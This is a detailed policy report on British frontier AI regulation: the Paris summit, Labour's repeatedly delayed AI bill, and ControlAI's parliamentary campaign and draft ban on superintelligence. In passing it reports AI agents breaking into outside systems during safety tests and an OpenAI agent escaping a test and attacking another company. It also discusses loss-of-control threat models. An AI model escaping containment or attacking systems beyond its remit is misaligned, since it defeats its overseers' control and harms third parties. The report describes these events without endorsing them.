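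Safety campaigners had hoped to build on Seoul. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, wanted the voluntary commitments replaced by a law requiring companies to test models before release and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. PauseAI UK called for a treaty to pause development (Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*). Rights groups also wanted binding rules. In Amnesty International's *Global/France* (2025), Damini Satija still called civil society's part in the main programme "wholly inadequate", despite the longer guest list.

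Much of the safety discussion around the Paris summit took place outside the official event. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit, but the official programme had no session for companies to report on them, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

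The final statement of the Paris summit (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) had 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. They agreed on priorities such as wider access to AI and sustainable development, and welcomed or proposed "observatories" to study AI's effects on energy and jobs. They "note" the earlier voluntary commitments but do not mention the shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul.

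Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The Law Gazette noted that Washington gave no formal reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Times reported that American officials had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final version omits existential risk but mentions the other two.

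Britain, by contrast, objected to what the declaration left out. A government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. Downing Street denied following the Americans. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly (*AI Action Summit*) that Britain might simply be trying to "stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. The security objection is plausible, since the text contains little on the subject, but if Britain wanted stronger language, it could also have signed and asked for more. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cyber security.

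Britain's refusal to sign divided campaigners who were otherwise equally disappointed. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought it put Britain's credibility on safe AI at risk. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign something so vague, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. ControlAI's Miotti had already dismissed a draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" in Transformer's *Leaked*. Britain therefore did what some safety campaigners wanted, partly for a reason they shared, but this did not bring them a stronger agreement. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal most clearly, hoping Britain would keep its opportunities to work closely with American partners.

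Rights groups were also disappointed. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* called the Paris summit a missed opportunity for AI governance based on human rights. Nick Moës, director of The Future Society, was slightly more positive. Moës told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations the group had received in a consultation before the summit, but also wanted stronger international action on systemic risks.

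India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026, and frontier safety did not return to the centre of the agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to put it back, arguing that a separate process limited to the most advanced models was more likely to win American support.

### Did the promises help campaigners or delay a law?

The Gemini dispute shows that a voluntary promise can be useful. PauseAI could quote Google's own words instead of arguing about how a responsible company should behave, and the pressure led Google to disclose facts it had withheld for months. But Google did not accept any of the three requests in its replies. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had picked Google partly because it was nearby. The method looks weaker against companies that have no London headquarters or care little about their reputation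 on safety. xAI had signed the same commitments but had still published no safety report on Grok 4, which it released in July 2025.

The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can argue that a new release falls outside them. OpenAI gave this reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

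Others think the summits gave ministers a reason to put off legislation. When Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory rules, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Rough says the government concentrated on the summits and the testing institute in the absence of a new regulatory framework. Critics cited in TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) thought that calls for binding action after Bletchley had given way to softer, voluntary approaches.

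Summits may give reluctant governments an excuse not to legislate, but they don't seem to stop governments that want to. Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto just after the Seoul summit, so two rounds of voluntary agreements had not removed the demand for a law. The EU took part in all three summits and still brought the AI Act into force between the Seoul and Paris summits.

The summits did give Britain one lasting reason to delay legislating on AI. Asked about Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, Twycross (2025), a culture minister, wrote in July that the government still intended to legislate, but that any law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". The Paris summit might have agreed on such an approach, but it had dropped the subject five months earlier.

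## Why has Britain's promised frontier AI bill not appeared?

Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and its ministers repeated the promise for at least a year without publishing a bill. Their reasons for waiting changed several times. By late 2026 their arguments against a bill were close to those Conservative ministers had made in 2023.

### The Conservatives leave a gap

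Rishi Sunak's government set out its AI policy in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It decided against creating a new AI regulator. Existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, would apply five principles under the laws they already had. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision, but had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later, unless the voluntary approach worked well enough.

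They feared that "rushing to legislate too early" would burden businesses and leave Britain with rules that soon became outdated. They also wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. They gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

Relying on existing regulators works well enough for a chatbot in a clinic, which a health regulator can watch, but badly for frontier AI. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, and no existing regulator was responsible for its developer. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, confirms that the government avoided regulating the technology or its infrastructure directly. In the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*, Michael Birtwistle of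 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned of "significant gaps". When the government published its response to the white paper consultation in February 2024, tech figures quoted in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* called for urgent legislation.

### What Labour promised

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC's Sunday politics programme that the party would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Companies would have to hand over their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Kyle said politicians had been too slow to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

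The 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence, which Jones quotes in full, also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made creating them an offence in 2025, in the data bill that peers had fought over, but the promise to regulate AI companies has not yet been fulfilled.

Ministers had already softened their promise of a bill by 17 July 2024, when the King's Speech said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The UK government's printed text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in brackets after the promises they would carry out, but names none after the sentence on AI. Coulter reported for Reuters at the time, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, that ministers had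 stopped short of proposing any specific law on AI, in a programme of more than 35 bills.

For a few months, though, the plan became more definite. The government told Parliament in a written statement that the law would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said in late 2024 that he would bring a bill in the current parliamentary session. Tech Monitor reported that the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from his department. The bill was fairly modest, because Kyle thought the voluntary agreements were working and mainly wanted to give legal force to what the companies had already said they would do.

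### Three delays

The first delay came within months. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported in March that the government was likely to hold the bill back to align with the United States, where Donald Trump had returned to office in January. Lord Holmes, who had just reintroduced his own AI bill, complained that ministers were "siding instead with the US and Big Tech".

In June 2025 Kyle gave a different reason for the delay. He now wanted the bill to cover copyright as well as safety, which would take at least another year. Tech Monitor, citing The Guardian, reported that the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might come in May 2026. There was a case for including copyright, since ministers had just spent weeks fighting the House of Lords over AI and copyright, and writers and musicians wanted an answer. But the change tied rules for a handful of AI developers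 to a dispute involving most of the country's creative industries, and neither side showed any sign of being ready to settle.

Ministers kept repeating the commitment. In an exchange published by Parallel Parliament, an MP asked whether the government would make companies test models before deployment. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, answered on 8 July 2025 that it "will bring forward AI legislation", without giving a date or mentioning testing. PoliticsHome reported that Lord Vallance, the science minister, also said the government remained committed that summer.

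Liz Kendall inherited little work on the bill when she replaced Kyle in September 2025. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that the government had apparently not even published a consultation, the usual step before a bill of this kind.

The third delay came with the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which included no AI bill, though the wider bill was due at about that time. Lewis Silkin (2026) called the omission "conspicuous". AI appeared instead in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxing powers" for companies to try out new products under controlled conditions. Figueiredo (2026) explained in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that companies could test AI tools with fewer safeguards than usual. Industry groups liked the idea but wanted clarity about the rest of the rules, while others worried about safety and weaker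 parliamentary scrutiny.

Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), concluded that the government had chosen to regulate AI through reforms of particular sectors instead of a separate law, which is close to the approach in the 2023 white paper. Ministers do have one new power, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October 2026 that they had not used it.

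### The turn to growth and security in 2025

The first two delays followed a change in what the government wanted from AI. In January 2025 Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, who had organised the Bletchley summit. They were mostly about building computing capacity, opening up public data and getting businesses and public services to use AI. Ministers had presented the plan and the frontier law together in a 2024 written statement, which cited an IMF estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity by up to 1.5% a year. Six months later, they had published the plan but not the bill. A critic writing for PoliticsHome objected that the plan had nothing on preventing the misuse of AI in surveillance and disinformation.

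On 14 February, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the institute's 2023 mandate, when ministers wanted it to examine social harms as well as extreme risks.

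Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Both statements are partly right. In a letter to the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that the institute would test models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. He also still shared the extinction campaigners' main concern. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this.

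So the institute lost part of the remit that mattered to rights groups, while for groups worried about catastrophe the main change was to its name. The latter had more reason to dislike the rest of the announcement, which showed the government seeking partnerships with companies it had promised to regulate. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services, and said ministers would seek similar deals with other leading companies.

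It is harder to establish how far the Trump administration affected the bill. The timing and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration are consistent with American influence. But the claim that ministers delayed the bill to please Washington comes from press reports and opponents such as Holmes, and Kyle's stated reason in June was copyright. Attracting American investment would have been a sufficient motive for delay even under a different president.

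### The case for waiting

Ministers have since made a better argument than any they offered in 2025. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during safety tests, journalists asked Narayan, the AI minister, whether testing should become compulsory. He replied that the priority was public safety and not "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He called it "really, really unique" that Britain could examine frontier models before release, and said only the United States could do the same. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) noted that he did not rule out a law.

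By the autumn he sounded less open to a bill. At the Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reports. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected compulsory independent testing, on the same BBC programme where Kyle had promised a statutory code. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argued that companies build frontier AI mainly in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to their models if it legislated alone.

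The access argument is serious. If a developer responded to a British law by launching later in Britain, or by no longer sharing models early, the institute would know less. British businesses would also lose out to competitors elsewhere. But this access is voluntary, and Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. American companies still sell their models in the EU despite its binding rules, though Britain has a smaller market and can't be sure of the same treatment. American and Chinese companies already dominated the field when Labour wrote its manifesto, so the party could have seen the difficulty Reynolds described in 2024.

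### How campaigners answered

Some of them condemned the shift outright. AI Now, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It thought the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI just as the big developers were moving into that market. It argued that such systems could themselves endanger national security, because attackers could exploit weaknesses in frontier models. On this view, a security institute may add to the risk it is meant to study if it helps bring AI into defence.

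ControlAI used the government's vocabulary. It asks parliamentarians to sign a statement, reproduced by lgonza, which says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement also praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, and asks Britain to deliver on "its promise" of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign it without criticising anything in the manifesto or the growth plan. ControlAI had started approaching parliamentarians in December 2024, two months before the institute changed its name, so it may have chosen this language independently of Kyle. Either way, the wording made the subject harder to dismiss for ministers who talked about security.

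The two responses lead to different laws. Someone who accepts the security framing will probably ask for tests of whether a model can help build weapons or escape control. Those tests wouldn't easily cover biased decisions about welfare or jobs, so the rights groups had good reason to fear that any frontier bill would leave their concerns out.

### What the polls measured

ControlAI also argued that voters wanted the bill. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the group, and TIME published the results the following month. Of those surveyed, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when they discussed regulation.

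The 60% matches the result of ControlAI's 2023 YouGov poll on a global ban, so the opinion appears to be lasting. With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points.

The questions are the weaker part of the poll. A campaign group commissioned them, and they mention no downside to requiring proof of safety before release. People might answer differently if they heard that the law could delay new products in Britain or send investment abroad, as ministers say they fear. It is also unclear what respondents understood by "smarter than humans", since calculators already outperform people at arithmetic. And the poll gives little indication of whether people would change their vote over the issue, so Kyle could accept the 87% figure and still conclude that delay would do the government little political harm.

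### Who had ministers' attention

Another explanation for the delays, offered by campaigners, is that ministers mostly heard from companies. The 530 meetings that lgonza and a co-author counted span both of Kyle's changes of plan. Technology department ministers held 314 of them, about five a week, and industry voices outnumbered others there by 8.7 to one. None of the department's meetings were with ControlAI.

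Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, the writers' group, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The writers declare both connections. They worked from official disclosures, so a sceptic can repeat the count.

Those disclosures don't show what changed a minister's mind. Besides writing the bill, the department was responsible for attracting data centres and putting AI into public services, and many of the meetings were presumably about that other work. Kyle was also meeting companies regularly in late 2024, while he was still promising to legislate that session. If access alone had settled the matter, he would probably have dropped the bill sooner. ControlAI is nearly absent partly because it chose to concentrate on backbenchers, and its briefing of the prime minister's office would not appear in a list of ministers' meetings. The figures make it likely that ministers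 knew the companies' objections in detail and the campaigners' arguments much less well, which is troubling even without proof that the companies dictated the outcome.

### The plan that lapsed under Starmer

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and almost immediately abolished the technology department. Koopman (2026), in *'Phenomenal waste of time'*, described the criticism that followed on 21 July. A week later Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered technology policy across the government and that experts were divided over the changes. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Even the new safety measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences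 against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, were issued under the names of four public bodies.

The Guardian reported in September 2026 that the department had drawn up plans under Starmer for compulsory tests of frontier models before release, and that these had lapsed before Burnham abolished it. The reorganisation therefore does not seem to explain the missing bill, since Starmer's government had already dropped the measure that campaigners most wanted from a first law.

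## How did ControlAI win over parliamentarians, and what does its count of supporters show?

While ministers postponed the frontier AI bill, ControlAI asked MPs and peers individually to support it publicly. By May 2026 the group listed 125 of them as supporters. It had recruited them quickly, and some later held debates and tabled an amendment. It is much less clear whether any of this influenced the government.

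### From a cold approach to a debate in Parliament

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. As *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes it, the group first writes policies to stop superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. It then informs everyone involved in democratic decisions, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and tries to get each of them to take a position. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, divides the work with British parliamentarians into five steps: cold contact, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

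ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching parliamentarians cold in December 2024. It also gives members of the public a tool for writing to their own representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, and the quarter or so who live in Britain have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and a co-author estimate that those emails produced only five to ten signatures, or at best one per thousand emails.

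ControlAI won over parliamentarians mainly by briefing them. About three of its staff worked on the briefings in Britain, while its total staff grew from nine to 15. García Martínez (2025), in *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, recalls that pairs of colleagues gave most of the early briefings, and that another eight meetings were with politicians' staff alone. Most lawmakers had still not heard of superintelligence or its dangers in December 2025, according to Miotti, quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. That probably made the briefings more persuasive, since few listeners would have heard the opposing arguments.

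ControlAI then asks the politician to sign its statement. Among those who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. The group also encourages supporters to speak out in their own words, and it offers help with speeches and legal drafting to those willing to act in Parliament. Fewer politicians do more than sign. By May 2026, lgonza had counted 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from the briefings, and 11 MPs had co-sponsored Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdown powers.

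### What a signatory agrees to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is three paragraphs long. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A politician can agree that they said this without sharing their view. Its strongest claim is that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and its only request is that Britain keep its promise of binding regulation.

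Signatories ask for regulation, but not for a ban or a pause. The statement doesn't name a bill, set a deadline or specify what the rules should require. lgonza and the co-author rate signing as a "high" commitment because it means publicly backing somewhat controversial rules on a technically complex subject. That rating seems generous, at least for Labour MPs, whose manifesto had already promised those rules.

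Signing up to ControlAI's campaign can commit a parliamentarian to little. Viscount Camrose, the Conservatives' former AI minister, is one of its most prominent supporters. When he spoke for his party in the Lords in January 2026, he asked for an agreed definition of human-level AI, better international coordination and more work on keeping AI in line with human goals, but he did not call for a British law.

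Others have described the list in ways that suggest its supporters agreed to more than they did. In another debate that month, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then described its proposals, including licences for advanced AI and a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A listener could easily have concluded that they had all endorsed the ban. Some supporters do want one. A supporter writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had also signed a separate open letter for an international prohibition. But the list alone doesn't show how many others would support a ban.

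### How the count grew

Of the 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then. If each had been with one politician who had not yet signed, a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters would have had to sign another way, for example by email or before their meeting began.

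Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in the second week of December 2025, after about a year, and added roughly 25 in the next five months, a rate of 60 a year. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, so some of the supporters in the devolved legislatures have presumably lost or left their seats.

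lgonza and the co-author put the 125 at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster without any devolved members. The 93 who sat there were between 6% and 7% of the total.

### Was that fast?

To judge the pace of ControlAI's campaign, lgonza and the co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Five of the others were about climate or the environment, including two by groups of Conservative MPs on opposite sides of the net zero debate. The other three concerned an EU referendum, international development and Palestinian rights.

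They consider Zero Hour the closest match. It is a small organisation that has sought parliamentary backing for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The most successful at changing the law was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005 and led to the Climate Change Act 2008. The yearly rates are:

- ControlAI: 125 supporters ÷ 16 months × 12 = about 94
- Zero Hour: 246 supporters ÷ 5.5 years = about 45
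- The Big Ask: 412 supporters ÷ 3.5 years = about 118

ControlAI's rate is about double Zero Hour's, but its total includes devolved politicians and a much larger share of peers. MPs matter most to a government that needs to win votes in the Commons, and counting only them changes the picture. (The table assumes that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were MPs.)

| Campaign | MPs signed | Time | MPs per year | Result |
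|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 months | about 35 | Debates and an amendment, but no law |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | No law |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

On this measure ControlAI and Zero Hour are level, and their efficiency is similar too. ControlAI recruited about 31 parliamentarians of all kinds per year for each staff member doing this work, while Zero Hour, with one or two such staff, recruited between 22 and 45. But Zero Hour also had help from more than 75,000 registered supporters, and it started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Getting 47 MPs to sign from that position is impressive, even if the speed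 isn't exceptional.

ControlAI compares less well with the Big Ask. In that campaign, 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion, which puts MPs' opinions on record but requires little of them. These motions lapse at the end of each session, so most of the 412 probably signed in much less than three and a half years. Friends of the Earth also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. Ministers put a climate bill in the Queen's Speech eighteen months after the Big Ask's launch, whereas ControlAI's campaign was in its eighteenth month when the King's Speech of May 2026 left out AI.

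There are reasons to treat the study cautiously beyond the links to ControlAI that its writers declare. They took much of their data from the campaign itself and recommended that donors give it more money. They also chose the eight campaigns, all fairly successful, and scored how demanding each request was. Some of the eight are hardly comparable, since Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign was signing up local councillors.

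PauseAI UK, which was left out, would have been a useful comparison on the same subject. Its volunteers got 63 parliamentarians to sign their letter to Google DeepMind in about two months in 2025. The letter made a narrower request than ControlAI's, and ControlAI's briefings may have made parliamentarians more willing to sign, but the result suggests that ControlAI's method was not the only one that worked.

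The writers invited criticism, but the post seems to have drawn no comments on the forum where it appeared. One reader raised a broader objection in the discussion of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reader was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning about deepfakes, but thought "the jury is still very much out" on whether calling for an immediate moratorium worked better than building support for the AI Security Institute and better testing. The comparison study does not answer this question, because it measures how quickly politicians signed, not what their support achieved. Its writers acknowledge this limitation, and that some of the 125 might have reached similar views without a briefing.

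### Three debates in two months

MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where they cannot hold votes. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two members of PauseAI for helping him prepare, according to Hansard (2025). ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery.

Mohamed warned of human extinction and asked for an AI bill. Other MPs had three minutes each and spent much of their time on chatbots, deepfakes, scams and schools. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who has signed ControlAI's statement, wanted a timetable for the bill and compulsory tests of frontier models before release. The Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley thought Parliament should regulate how people use AI, and compared regulating the technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Narayan, speaking for the government, also said regulators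 should deal with most AI at the point of use, and he would not commit to a bill.

ControlAI had a bigger part in the two Lords debates that followed. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked the group for helping with his speech (Hansard, 2026). He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. This went well beyond the statement he had signed.

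Nine of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister are on ControlAI's published list, but they did not all have the same concerns. Baroness Kidron was more concerned about Britain's dependence on American technology. She argued that AI would escape human control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible", rather than because it had suddenly become clever. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. He personally thought a single bill would struggle to cover everything. That sidestepped the question, because Labour had promised rules for only a handful of companies.

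### The moratorium debate

On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), he argued that the companies were in a race that none could leave on its own, because each felt compelled to keep up with its competitors. He thought governments could stop the race together, because even the great powers would lose if they lost control of their military systems or infrastructure to AI. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who has signed ControlAI's statement, argues similarly in a commentary for RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

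Hunt pointed out that governments had signed arms treaties during the Cold War, and that more than 98% of countries had since ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited Demis Hassabis, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, an offer that requires little of him while the others refuse.

Hunt borrowed another argument from Baroness Harding, a Conservative who had spoken on 8 January. In the early 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Britain therefore decided on a limit before scientists were able to reach it. This is a good argument for acting early, but it is less helpful on enforcement, because Parliament could control British laboratories, whereas most companies building frontier AI are elsewhere.

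Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed with Hunt about the danger and called a moratorium "highly desirable". But she thought it impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct anyone else who tried. She preferred measures Britain could take alone. Researchers would have to tell the government what they were working on, and companies would have to report how they used AI and submit to audits.

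Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable" after consulting colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. He used a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, the ability of an unskilled person, to level 5, better than every human. He said AI had reached level 5 in narrow tasks such as predicting protein shapes, but general AI was only at level 1. He wanted the government to concentrate on the next level, starting with a consultation on regulation that would consider compulsory safety testing. His point about enforcement doesn't depend on his estimate of AI's progress, which may soon be out of date.

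The Conservative Lord Markham pressed that point further. He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would leave the West behind. Hunt had asked for an international agreement rather than a one-sided moratorium, but any agreement would have to deal with cheating. Lord Goldsmith had suggested part of an answer three weeks earlier. He said the most advanced AI needs very large data centres and specialised chips, which depend on a small supply of manufacturing machines. Inspectors could watch all of these, at least for as long as the most dangerous systems need so much equipment.

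Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five broadly favoured a moratorium and five doubted that it was possible or wise. ControlAI's list includes four of those in favour and none of the doubters. So every signatory among these peers was willing to speak for a much stronger policy. But the debate suggests that the campaign had not yet persuaded many sceptics, including some who took the danger seriously.

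Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She described the institute's voluntary work with companies as "the best way to proceed" and said she could not speculate about legislation. She thought Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI as well as careful about the risks.

### The September letter

ControlAI put the stronger request to Burnham in a letter of 11 September 2026, three days after Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, asking the prime minister to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, beginning with "a coalition of the willing". Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

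This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the list of 125, because the signatories endorsed a specific bill. Only MPs and peers signed it, so its smaller total is best compared with the 93 supporters at Westminster in May. The request for a ban attracted at least three-quarters as many people. One signatory, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, is not on ControlAI's published list, so the two groups were not identical.

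The government still said no. More than 70 supporters were enough to get a story in the Guardian, but they made up only about one in 20 members of the two Houses. Many were peers, whose votes cannot bring down a government.

### Attention in Downing Street

By then the prime minister was also discussing the dangers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged in the Commons in September that AI poses "risks to national security". On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, a principle that the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*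 (2026) set out the same day.

ControlAI may have helped to bring this about. It had briefed the prime minister's office, though lgonza's account of the briefing dates from before Burnham took office, and its supporters had been raising loss of control in Parliament for almost a year. But other events could explain the change at least as well. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a test and attacked another company. Burnham's September remarks came after an Anthropic researcher warned that AI had a greater than 10% chance of threatening human survival within a decade, and after a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about that report in the Commons.

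Policy has moved less. Baroness Berger, who leads the parliamentary campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed in July that Burnham's appointment of an AI minister to attend cabinet was significant. For her, success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with safeguards, and serious investment in British AI, which ministers would find easy to support. In November Burnham came close to that recognition, but he proposed a principle for other countries to agree to, not a law. Days later Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing, a much milder measure than the ban.

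## What would ControlAI's proposed laws do?

More than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham to support a ban that ControlAI drafted with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The ban is far more detailed than the three-paragraph statement backed by ControlAI's listed supporters, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step towards an international agreement. ControlAI also worked with Sobel on a separate, narrower proposal, an amendment called NC12, which would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency.

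Sobel introduced the ban on 8 September 2026. Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and Stan quotes its aim as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has the same aim. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition of superintelligence from Sobel's bill that matches the draft almost word for word. The draft's 42 clauses are therefore a good guide to how ControlAI wants the ban to work.

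MPs were due to give the bill its second reading, the first full debate, on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. The Commons had five hours for all of them, so it almost certainly did not reach Sobel's. Without government support, the bill very probably made no progress.

### Defining superintelligence by what it could defeat

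ControlAI defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously harm Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system with this ability meets the definition even if it has never harmed anyone.

This definition avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. A system that solved every open problem in mathematics would be legal if it posed no threat to the state. A system that could cripple the army would be illegal even if it lacked general ability, so the ban might cover a specialised cyber weapon that few people would call superintelligent. The ban also binds the Crown, so it could create difficulties for the British military's own weapons.

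It is harder to see how anyone would apply the definition in time, because nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat the British state. Officials would have to judge from warning signs, which much of the draft covers.

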